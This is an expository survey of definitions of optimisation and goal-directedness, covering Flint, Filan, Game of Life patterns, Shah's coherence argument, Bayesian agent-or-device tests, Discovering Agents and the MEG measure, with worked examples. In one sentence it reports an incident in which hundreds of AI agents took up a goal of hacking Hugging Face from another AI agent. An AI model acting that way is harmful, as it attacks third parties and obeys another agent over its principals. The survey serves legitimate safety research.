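*Retargetability* is how small a change to the system can make it pursue a different target. In the square-root program, replacing the 2 in the formula with a 3 makes the estimate converge to 1.7321. Turning a thermostat's dial changes its target temperature, though a reader of Flint's essay noted that tampering with its thermometer would also work. If the thermometer reads three degrees low, the room settles three degrees higher. Changing where a rolling ball comes to rest generally requires reshaping the valley.

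A high score on one dimension can come with new weaknesses. Flint imagines adding a robot to the valley to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it, which makes the system more robust. But one flipped bit in the robot's memory could disable it, and another could make it carry the ball to the highest point. Without the robot, no change that small would have stopped the ball from rolling down.

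### Bottle caps, livers and trees

Two of the cases on which Flint tested his definition came from Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018). Filan criticises definitions, among which he counts Yudkowsky's, that say a system optimises a quantity if the quantity would be much lower without the system, or with the system doing something random. A bottle cap fits such a definition because water stays in a bottle much more reliably with a cap than without one, yet the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed for that job. Filan concedes that this example isn't very compelling, because Yudkowsky can answer that "a rigid object of a certain shape" is the simpler description.

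Filan's second example is harder to dismiss. Without his liver he would be dead and earning nothing, and he finds it difficult to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. If we measure optimisation by comparing outcomes with and without the liver, it is an excellent optimiser of his bank balance, but it seems more accurate to describe it as an organ that breaks down toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion.

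Flint does not count the capped bottle of water as an optimising system because its target set is no smaller than its basin, as both consist of the arrangements with all the water inside. This reason seems weak, because an observer could define the basin more widely, to include water anywhere in the room. His better reason is that a molecule that gets out has no tendency to go back in. A reader proposed a cap that lets molecules in but not out. In a sealed room, wandering molecules would eventually pass through such a cap and stay in the bottle. That bottle would be an optimising system, but the ordinary one still wouldn't be, however widely the basin was defined.

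Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is the part doing the optimising. He argues that a person trying to earn money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimising system, and that the liver is a necessary part of it. He compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. That is a reasonable answer about livers, but it does not provide a definition that one could check against a neural network's code before running it. Filan hoped for such a definition because he was worried that programmers might unknowingly train a network that carries out an optimisation of its own. He wrote in a later review that he knew of no definition that could be checked this way.

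A ball in a valley is a weak case of optimisation by Flint's test. It reaches the bottom from any point on the slopes and after any moderate push, but not if somebody carves it into a cube. Nagel's condition of independence would presumably exclude both the ball and the pendulum. Flint sees no need for a sharp line because he thinks optimisation is a matter of degree, ranging from the ball alone to the ball with a clever robot.

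A tree does much better than the ball. It grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and if somebody cuts through the trunk it can sprout a new one. No single part does the optimising. Even the DNA doesn't, because every cell has its own copy, and the DNA can do nothing without the cell's machinery and the water and energy that the rest of the tree collects. Natural selection explains how such a tree came to exist, but it doesn't help this one grow from its seed. The tree is also hard to retarget, since giving it leaves of another shape would mean editing the genes in all its cells at once.

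Ramana Kumar suggested a less welcome example, a galaxy with a large black hole at its centre, which would count as optimising for a bigger black hole. Stars in stable orbits don't fall in, but gas and stars that lose speed end up in the hole from a great many starting points, even if they are pushed slightly off course. The definition therefore includes the galaxy, just as it includes the ball. Accepting this is consistent, though it means that "optimising system" covers much that nobody would think of as pursuing anything.

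The opposite error arises with a program that minimises a function in one go. To minimise x² − 6x, it works out the slope, 2x − 6, sets it to zero and solves for x = 3. It has no running estimate to improve, and overwriting an intermediate result makes the answer wrong. One critic's main objection to Flint's definition was that it excludes such programs, which he thought surely optimise. A defender suggested treating the whole computer as the system, so that going from "problem loaded" to "answer stored" is a path through its configurations. The critic replied that the set of starting configurations then needn't include the finished ones, so the computer doesn't move into a smaller part of that set. The defender could enlarge the basin of starting configurations to include the finished ones, but the program would still fail to correct a wrong intermediate result. It would score as many bits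 of optimisation power as a slower program that finds the same minimum by gradient descent.

### How the description changes the verdict

When a metal bar is heated at one end and left alone, its temperature evens out, whichever end was hot. It evens out again if somebody warms the middle. Whether this makes the bar an optimising system depends on how one describes the bar. In a crude model, 1,000 units of heat can each be in the left or the right half. If the description gives only the left half's share of the heat, an even distribution (say, a share between 45% and 55%) takes up a tenth of the possible range, which makes it a fairly small target. If the description lists which half each unit is in, about 99.9% of all arrangements count as even, so the target is nearly the whole space.

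Flint uses the second kind of description for the universe, which is drifting towards maximum disorder. He concludes that the universe is at best an extremely weak optimising system, because almost all possible arrangements of matter are disordered. But the same reasoning is a problem for his better examples. A ball comes to rest because friction turns its energy of motion into heat, which can spread through the ground in vastly more ways than there were places to put the ball. A reader raised this difficulty about trees, arguing that entropy never falls in a closed system, so the final set of microscopic arrangements can't be smaller than the initial one.

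Flint anticipates part of the objection. He suggests allowing an outside source of power, or requiring the tendency to last only up to a stated time. These changes help with the problem that a tree in a sealed chamber eventually dies and decays, but they don't show that the ball's target is small at the level of atoms, where Flint says the analysis of any optimising system should be grounded. The target is small only if one records the ball's position and ignores the heat.

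An observer can also artificially shrink the target relative to the number of possible starting configurations. Suppose a programmer adds ten unused bits to the square-root program and makes it reset them to zero at every step. The number of possible starting configurations rises 1,024-fold and the target set stays the same size, but the program is no better at finding square roots. The reader who raised this problem suggested requiring the simplest adequate description. He expected some dependence on the observer to remain, but hoped to at least put a bound on how far two observers could disagree.

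The boundary of the system matters as well. Flint says a satellite is not an optimising system, because a nudge moves it into a new orbit and it doesn't return to the old one. A reader replied that a satellite in low orbit gradually loses speed to the thin air and ends as burnt debris on the ground, from almost any starting orbit. The satellite therefore qualifies if the target is debris on the ground. It also qualifies if the target is its original orbit, provided one counts its correcting thrusters as part of the system and the drag as a disturbance. This flexibility is awkward but manageable, since few people would object to stating the system and the target before judging whether the system optimises.

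A more technical objection concerns the word "smaller". The essay *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* considers a square-root algorithm that works on all positive real numbers and ends somewhere in a narrow interval around the root. The interval contains exactly as many numbers as the whole positive line, because the two sets can be paired off with none left over. In this sense the target isn't smaller than the basin, although the algorithm plainly did something. The problem doesn't arise on a real computer, which stores only finitely many numbers, but it does for a ball on a smooth slope, which has infinitely many possible positions.

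The essay's remedy is to require that the target be less probable than the basin, however many configurations each contains. This also handles finite cases better, since moving into a small set is no achievement if that set was likely anyway. But it requires a probability distribution over configurations, which brings back the choice of baseline that makes scores in bits so hard to compare.

Some goals have no target set to measure. A traveller who wants to go as fast as possible will try to speed up from whatever state she is in. Flint notes this problem for the person earning money, whose bank balance has no upper limit. Several readers proposed replacing the target set with a utility function while keeping the requirement about disturbances. The revised definition would also include a powerful machine whose only aim is to keep a chess position undisturbed for as long as possible, and which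 has no further aim once a piece has moved. Flint's definition excludes this machine, as it excludes a bottle cap, because its target set and basin are identical.

### Definitions in the Game of Life

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried to define robustness and retargetability precisely in a world simple enough to specify completely. Conway's Game of Life is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Some patterns of live cells behave like objects. A *block*, four cells in a square, stays where it is. A *glider* travels diagonally across the grid. An *eater* can absorb a glider that runs into it and return to its original shape.

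An eater and its surroundings are made of the same kind of cells, so nothing in the grid marks where the agent stops and the environment begins. Krakovna and Kumar therefore define an operation that places a pattern into a *context*, which is a state of the rest of the board. A pattern is *robust* for a set of outcomes P within a set of contexts C if the board reaches an outcome in P at some later tick whenever it starts with the pattern in a context from C. The basin of attraction is the largest C for which this holds. For example, an eater is robust for the outcome "only the eater is left on the board" within contexts that contain only gliders on course to be eaten.

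In this scheme, disturbances don't require outside intervention, because a context can include a glider that will hit the pattern a thousand ticks later. The study compares the eater to Flint's ball in a valley and classes both as optimising systems, while it compares the block to the bottle cap and the glider to the satellite.

The block does recover from some disturbances. If one of its four cells dies, the empty place has three live neighbours, so the cell returns at the next tick. But an extra live cell beside the block can destroy it. Since the block recovers from the loss of any one cell but not from many other disturbances, it fits Flint's view that optimisation is a matter of degree better than it fits a plain "no".

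A pattern is *retargetable* for a set of goals if, for each goal, a small change turns it into a pattern that is robust for that goal, and the set of contexts is the same for every goal. For example, rotating a *glider gun*, a pattern that keeps producing gliders, can send the gliders into any quarter of the board. Changing the input to a pattern that works as a general-purpose computer can change its output.

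This last example suggests that making a system easy to redirect may also make it less robust. If a small change to the input can give the computer a new target, a stray glider that alters the input might do the same by accident. Krakovna and Kumar present this trade-off as speculation and leave open how general it is. A designer could presumably reduce it by protecting the input from all but authorised changes, as a locked cover does for a thermostat.

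The study doesn't settle what "small" means for a set of outcomes or for a change to a pattern. It lists candidates, such as the number of outcomes, the number of cells changed, or the length of the shortest program that generates the set, but finds none of them clearly right. This matters because any pattern is robust if the set of outcomes is undemanding enough.

The authors ran into a related problem. They first counted an empty board as an optimising system, since stray groups of one or two live cells die out and leave it empty again. They withdrew the example after realising that every finite pattern has empty space around it where stray cells die out in the same way, so by that criterion every finite pattern would be an optimising system.

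### A Go player with a master behind him

Filan later found a counterexample of the opposite kind to the definitions he had criticised. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he imagines himself playing Go well, thinking through the consequences of each move. Unknown to him, the champion Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he vanishes or starts to play badly. Removing Filan would therefore make his side more likely to win, so he achieves almost nothing when judged against what would happen in his absence. If Shin would have won 98 games in 100 from the same position, Filan's victory counts as 0.03 bits of optimisation.

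Filan thinks Flint's definition correctly classifies him as optimising to win, at least against a weaker opponent. He adjusts to the other player's moves and steers towards a win from many positions. One reader was less sure that the low score was wrong, because if Filan only wants his side to win, failing to hand over to Shin is a shortcoming in how he pursues that goal. But Filan doesn't know that Shin is there, and his ignorance doesn't change how he chooses his moves.

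The measure in bits still works if the baseline is random legal moves, which would give Filan a high score whether or not anyone was standing behind him. Flint's definition also requires a choice, about where to draw the system's boundary. It applies to whole systems, and the room with Shin in it reaches a win more reliably than the room without him. To credit the robustness to Filan, one has to draw the boundary around the two players and the board, leaving Shin outside.

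## Goal-directedness as how well a goal predicts behaviour

Flint's definition applies to whole systems that reach a target, and leaves open which part, if any, pursues it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett started instead from the observer, who may ascribe a goal to something when doing so helps predict what it will do. In what Dennett called the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do next. The *physical stance* means predicting its behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of.

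*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes up some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path better than "it wants to reach the ground", which doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple and both predict what it does. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a network that plays well by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes six words. So a goal can be the better description even of a system that doesn't plan.

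Attributing a goal to an animal can change what we predict it will do. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay on AI risk, describes an experiment in which a rat hears a note, takes three steps, presses a lever and gets food. The rat is then moved six steps away from the lever. An observer who had recorded only its movements would expect it to take three steps and make the pressing motion without reaching the lever, while an observer who thinks the rat is walking to the lever would expect six steps.

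The essay distinguishes two properties that make this kind of prediction work. One is *internal coherence*, which means that the parts of the system work towards the same end. An ant infected with a certain parasite lacks it, because the ant forages for its own survival but climbs a blade of grass every night, where a grazing animal may eat it. The other is *behavioural flexibility*, the ability to get round obstacles. A cactus has little of it, because it grows spines that protect it from herbivores even in a greenhouse, where there are none.

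*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, defends the idea that AI agents have goals against the objection that software cannot have them and that any goal belongs to the human operator. It points out that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. It also cites an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after another AI agent rather than a human supplied it. The introduction still lists precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" among the contributions mathematicians could make.

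### Every behaviour maximises something

Some goal fits any behaviour, so a definition of goal-directedness must require more than that a goal fits. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this fact against a common argument about advanced AI. The argument starts from *coherence theorems*. These show that anyone who breaks the rules of probability and expected utility is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and does better in at least one situation. A capable AI system would presumably avoid dominated strategies, so it would maximise expected utility and therefore, the argument concludes, pursue goals.

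Shah attacked the last step in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. For any policy, one can write down this utility function:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The history h is everything that has happened so far. Consider a robot that only twitches, in a fixed pattern. Each twitch in the pattern earns 1 and any other movement earns 0, so the robot collects the highest total possible. It is a perfect maximiser of expected utility, though nobody would say that it is trying to achieve anything. (If some action could end the run early, the robot might gain by breaking the pattern once in order to keep going. Paying nothing after the first departure closes that gap.)

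The trick works because this utility function rewards the actions themselves. Suppose a commuter pays a euro to swap her bus pass for a tram pass, another to swap that for a metro pass, and a third to get the bus pass back. No utility function that depends only on her pass and her money can account for these trades, but one that depends on the whole history can, by rewarding her for swapping in circles.

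The replies to Shah mostly accept the construction but dispute its importance. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the argument as technically sound but finds that it misses a connection between coherence and goals. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) concludes that Shah was broadly right but that the issue is more complicated. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence still pushes systems towards consistently making certain favoured outcomes more likely. Shah's point still holds in a limited form. Anyone who predicts that an AI system will pursue goals needs a further reason to think that it will care about outcomes, perhaps that its developers rewarded outcomes during training.

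A measure of goal-directedness has the same problem. Unless something rules out utility functions like the twitching robot's, every system that behaves predictably will get the maximum score.

### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's two stances into competing hypotheses. A *device* follows a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. An *agent* has a utility function, and the observer works out which actions would serve it. If the observer starts out thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

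P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each hypothesis covers many rules or many goals, so the probability it gives the behaviour is a weighted average over all of them. The agents may also make mistakes. At each step an agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1.

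The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right. The possible goals are the four balloons. A device's rule can use only the triangle's last move and what is in the square ahead. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or almost 300 trillion, deterministic rules.

Even ten steps can be informative. Suppose the triangle moves up a straight corridor towards a distant red balloon, and each step is the only best one. Averaged over ε, the probability of the ten steps given that goal is 1/11. The red balloon is one of four possible goals, so the probability under the agent hypothesis is about 1/44. A device needs only one rule to be right, "keep going up if the way is clear", and the probability under the device hypothesis is 1/286. The odds are therefore 6.5 to 1 in favour of an agent. If the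 corridor instead turns right after five steps, the probability under the agent hypothesis is still 1/44. But a device now needs three rules to be right, one for going up, one for the wall at the corner and one for going right, so the probability under the device hypothesis falls to 1/7,840 and the odds in favour of an agent rise to 178 to 1.

The published trials used longer paths. Each number in the table is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability under the hypothesis, so a lower number means a better explanation.

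| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The roundabout trip still counts as an agent's because the blue balloon is so hard to reach that few simple rules would get there. The change of balloon counts as an agent's only if the hypothesis allows agents to switch goals occasionally. Without that allowance, the agent's number is 92.1 and the behaviour counts as a device's. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall also counted as a device, although an onlooker might say it wanted to avoid walls.

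The test gave the random walk a 92% probability of being a device. But a third hypothesis, which always gave each of the four moves a probability of one quarter, would have scored 138.6 and beaten both. The test cannot return "neither", so a result of "device" may only mean that the agent hypothesis did slightly worse.

These trials avoid the triviality problem by allowing only four goals. The general version of the theory instead favours simpler descriptions, giving an n-bit description a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Ascribing a goal to the twitching robot requires listing its twitches in the utility function. That takes about as many bits as listing them in a device's rule, so explaining it by a goal has no advantage. AlphaGo's network is the opposite case, because its goal takes far fewer bits to describe than its rule.

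But a device's rule can be any computer program, including one that contains a planner and a goal. The device description is therefore never longer than the agent description by more than the length of a planner, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising computing time, which would count heavily against devices that plan. Agents would not be penalised for planning, so everything might look like an agent, and they suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for each bit of a goal. They accept that Bayes' theorem does not determine the right penalties, and present the result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's knowledge and biases.

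### The rock in the pipe

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this method uses only a system's actual behaviour. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could, so the method might classify it as an agent. A single choice between two options also provides little evidence for the method, because the description of that behaviour is already too short for a goal to shorten it.

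Their own definition is that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices for profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock, by contrast, would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice, so it goes where it meant to with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

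0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose the experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse has enough trials to find out. Left becomes the 0.7 choice, and a mouse that wants cheese switches. It should also switch if the cheese stays put and the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four.

Further experiments can separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the experimenter hands out cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. But the mouse responds to changes in where the cheese is even when the cheese has no further effects, so the cheese is an end in itself. If the mouse's choices stop affecting anything, it stops adapting altogether. Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into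 an algorithm that changes one feature of the system at a time, records which others respond, and labels some variables as decisions and others as the goals of those decisions.

The labels are provably correct under five assumptions, including that every agent responds in the best possible way to every change and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. Real animals and laboratories don't meet these two assumptions. Under weaker conditions, the algorithm still finds the decisions but may also label other things as decisions.

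This approach doesn't count a utility function's fit to past behaviour, so Shah's construction doesn't work against it. The robot is not an agent, because it twitches in the same way whatever its twitches cause.

The test also excludes the thermostat. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would switch it on when the room was cold and leave it on as the room got colder. Its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They take the same view of *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The training process would produce a different policy in a different world, but the finished policy usually can't change. They regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever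 made them. That is persuasive for a thermostat, but it makes the result depend heavily on what one counts as part of the system, since a rock that a plumber had cut to fit the pipe would pass the test together with the plumber.

### Measuring the mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares some authors with *Discovering Agents*, raises other objections to it. One can draw the same causal system with or without the variables that represent how each part works, and the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included. The algorithm is also hard to apply in practice, and it classifies a system as either an agent or not, whereas Dennett's idea suggests that agency is a matter of degree. MacDermott and colleagues propose *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that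 it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it chooses at random.

Their mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese on the left or the right with equal probability. It sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility function to test is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The calculation needs a model of how something with that goal would behave. Assuming perfect pursuit would be too strict, because this mouse errs one time in five. MacDermott and colleagues therefore take every average utility that a policy could achieve, and for each one they use the most random policy that achieves it. "Most random" means having the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and it keeps the model from assuming anything beyond the goal and the level of success. With a single choice, these policies all have the same form:

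P(towards the cheese) = e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β)

β (beta) stands for how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches the cheese more often. The best prediction for this mouse comes from β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. At that value, e^β is 2 and e^−β is 1/2, so the formula gives 2 ÷ (2 + 1/2) = 0.8.

The last step is to score the prediction. The model gives the mouse's choice a probability of 0.8 when it goes towards the cheese and 0.2 when it doesn't, so the average logarithm is

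0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random choice gives every move a probability of one half, and ln ½ = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. These figures are in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.69 converts 0.19 nats to 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two options.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG in nats | MEG in bits |
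|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 0% | 0.69 | 1 |

In general, for a policy π and a utility function U,

MEG = max over m of E_π [ Σ ( log m(D) − log (1 ÷ number of options) ) ]

Here m runs through the model policies, and m(D) is the probability that m assigns to the choice D, given what the system could observe. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows its own policy.

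Changing the scale of the utilities doesn't change MEG, because β adjusts to compensate. If the value of cheese doubles, the best β halves and the prediction stays the same. With β fixed at 1, a perfect mouse would appear more goal-directed after the doubling, because the model would expect it to reach the cheese 98% of the time instead of 88%. MEG is also zero for any utility function whose value the system can't affect, so a mouse scores zero for pursuing sunny weather, however regular its habits are.

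### When one decision leads to another

In a maze, the value of a turn depends on the turns that come after it. The algorithm for MEG therefore works backwards. It first assigns each possible last action the utility it leads to. An earlier action gets its immediate utility plus a value for the situation it leads to, which is

(1 ÷ β) × log Σ exp(β × value of each action available there)

For large β, this is close to the value of the best available action, since a reliable agent would take that action. The model policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value).

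The algorithm then compares the model's average utility with the system's, raising β if the system does better and lowering it if the system does worse. The 80% mouse's average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If β starts at 0, where the model averages zero, and moves by the full difference each time, it goes to 0.6, then 0.663, then 0.683, and approaches 0.693. Predictive accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a lower local maximum. For a perfect system, β grows forever, but the score still approaches its limit.

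Often the observer doesn't know which utility function to test. MacDermott and colleagues suggest searching a class of utility functions, such as all those that a neural network of a certain size can represent, and reporting the highest score found. The search adjusts the utility function and β together. It can stop at a local maximum, so the result is a lower bound on the highest score in the class.

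One theorem implies that an observer can find signs of long-term goals in short-term effects. Suppose a squirrel's choices today affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. Then its MEG for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its MEG for next week's.

To block the triviality problem, the observer chooses which variables the utility function may depend on and leaves out the system's own actions. If utility could depend on actions, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score. (For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.) The restriction rules out Shah's original construction but not a similar one. If the variables include the mouse's position at each moment, a utility function can reward it for being on each square of its path exactly when it gets there, which makes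 any fixed path through the maze uniquely optimal. Penalising complicated utility functions, as Orseau and colleagues do, would help, and MacDermott and colleagues mention it as an alternative.

### Ten columns and a cliff

The experiments took place in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts at the top left and the goal square is at the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind carries the agent one square further up than its chosen move would 30% of the time. The agent receives a reward of +10 for the goal square, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square.

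MacDermott and colleagues first made a good policy act randomly some share of the time, and MEG fell as that share rose. With respect to the true reward, it fell from 2.4 at 10% to 0.2 at 50%, and was close to zero from 70% onwards. When the search could choose any utility function over the squares, the score fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to about 0.1.

A little randomness also lowers the MEG score sharply. In the other experiment, a policy with no random moves scored 37.8 for the true reward, against 2.4 here. A likely reason is that MEG's models make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while random moves are as likely to lead off the cliff as into a harmless detour. Accounting for the falls requires a lower β, which raises the predicted rate of mistakes everywhere. If this is right, MEG undervalues systems that pursue a goal well but have occasional glitches.

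The other experiment made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to as many as four and measured the best policy for each version.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | Highest MEG found for any utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward falls by more than half overall, because more policies do well on an easy goal, which makes success weaker evidence of trying. Optimisation power is also lower for easy targets. The score rises slightly from three squares to four, although the text accompanying the results describes only a decrease.

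The right-hand column stays high because the best policy heads for the nearest squares even when the goal has four, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the true reward does. In the first row, the search found a function that predicts the moves less well than the true reward does. The true reward was presumably among the functions the search could have found, so the search must have missed the best one, which is consistent with the warning about lower bounds.

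### Failing on purpose, and other oddities

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit, the same as one that always finds it. Its optimisation power would be zero, because it ends up with the worst outcome. MacDermott and colleagues argue that the high score is justified because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They note that one could add a minus sign to the score of any policy that does worse than random, but they leave it out for simplicity. A reader would need that sign to tell whether a system is helping or hindering a goal.

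The score also depends on what the observer records and in how much detail. If the mouse is heading for a warm corner and the observer only records cheese, MEG may be misleadingly low. A choice recorded as left or right can contribute at most 1 bit, while the same movement recorded as one of eight directions can contribute up to 3. MacDermott and colleagues therefore read MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and say that a system may have goals even when those variables provide no evidence of them.

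Two almost identical policies can get very different MEG scores. For example, a maze might start with a fork, where the left path leads to an empty room with no way back and the right path leads through ten junctions to the cheese. Two mice would each wander at random in the room and take the correct turn at every junction. They differ only at the fork, but the one that goes right scores 11 bits and the one that goes left scores at most 1. MEG reflects only the situations a system gets into, so it can miss abilities and aims that would show up elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining it with experimental changes like those in *Discovering Agents*, but leave this for later work. MEG already requires the ability to run various policies in the system's environment, and the calculation may be too slow for large environments.

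A 2025 successor, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, treats failure and skill differently by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means no better than random, and a negative score means worse than random. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated what the agent could do. Suppose a mouse with a poor sense of smell can reach the cheese at most 80% of the time. If it does so 80% of the time, it scores 1, although its MEG is still 0.28 bits. This score is closer to what people mean by trying hard. But researchers have to measure the capabilities separately, and the method works only for tasks where they can identify the relevant capabilities.

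Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They argue that if the maze contains no cheese, all routes are equally good, so random wandering looks the same as the pursuit of cheese. They conclude that the definition is too permissive. They give a similar example in which the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. The formula handles both cases better than they allow. If every policy leads to the same utility, the only model policy is the random one, and every mouse scores zero. They concede this for the missing cheese but answer that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This seems a quibble, since a score of zero means that none of them is goal-directed at all. A more serious problem is that a mouse searching hard for cheese that isn't there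 also scores zero.

Their question about how finely to describe a goal is more troubling. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still come if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow? In a maze with one piece of cheese, these goals predict the same moves and get the same score. An experimenter can tell some of these goals apart by swapping the cheese for something else, but there are always finer distinctions to test.

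Adding a second mouse creates a different problem. MEG treats everything outside the system as a fixed background, but two mice competing for one piece of cheese respond to each other. If one sees the other walking away from the cheese, it has to judge whether the other is bluffing or has a bad sense of smell, and that depends on what the other expects it to do. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the work they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. Most of that is already implied by Dennett's approach, which ties goals to what helps an observer predict. Rajcic and Søgaard's cases also show that observers with equally good predictions can still disagree about what the goal is.

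Some researchers therefore look inside the system as well. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. The observer must see everything relevant and be free to design new environments, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and carry it over perfectly to each new environment. Because language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions, the study also probed their internal states for information about the goal. MacDermott and colleagues similarly planned to apply MEG to utility functions that take a neural network's hidden states as input.

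## How a route planner finds the best route

A route planner's programmers write down its goal, whereas researchers have to infer the goal of a neural network. A planner has three parts. The *objective* gives each route a score, such as its total travel time. The *map* lists the junctions and the road segments between them, with a time for each segment. The *search procedure* uses the map to find the route with the lowest score.

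A fault in any part can spoil the route. A planner whose objective is only to minimise travel time may put a nervous cyclist on a dual carriageway. If the map still includes a bridge that closed last week, the planner will route drivers across it, however well it searches. A poor search procedure can miss a better route on the map.

*Google Maps 101* describes what goes into Google's objective and map. Google predicts the time for each road segment by combining past and live traffic data. For example, traffic on the 280 freeway in Northern California typically moves at 65 miles per hour between 6 and 7 a.m. but at only 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. When lockdowns cut traffic worldwide by up to half in early 2020, the old patterns became misleading, so Google changed its models to favour data from the previous two to four weeks. Google Maps also considers how direct a road is and whether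 it is paved. The map records which roads are gravel, and the objective includes how much drivers mind gravel. A planner can combine the two into one number per segment, so the search procedure only has to find the route with the lowest total.

### Six junctions by hand

Edsger Dijkstra published the standard search algorithm in 1959. Suppose a driver wants to get from A to F on a map with six junctions. All the roads are straight and two-way, and the speed limit is 60 km/h.

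| Road | Length | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 4 km | 5 min |
| B–F | 4 km | 9 min |
| A–C | 5 km | 6 min |
| C–F | 5 km | 6 min |
| A–D | 4 km | 4 min |
| D–E | 5 km | 5 min |

F is 8 km east of A. B is the congested town centre halfway between them, and C is on a bypass to the north. D and E are west of A, in the wrong direction.

Dijkstra's algorithm keeps a list of junctions it has found a route to, with the fastest time so far for each. At each step it removes the junction with the shortest time from the list and examines it, checking whether each road out of it gives a faster route to the junction at the other end. The algorithm stops when it removes the destination from the list.

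| Junction examined | Minutes from A | New or improved times |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | D 4, B 5, C 6 |
| D | 4 | E 9 |
| B | 5 | F 14 |
| C | 6 | F 12 |
| E | 9 | none |
| F | 12 | stop |

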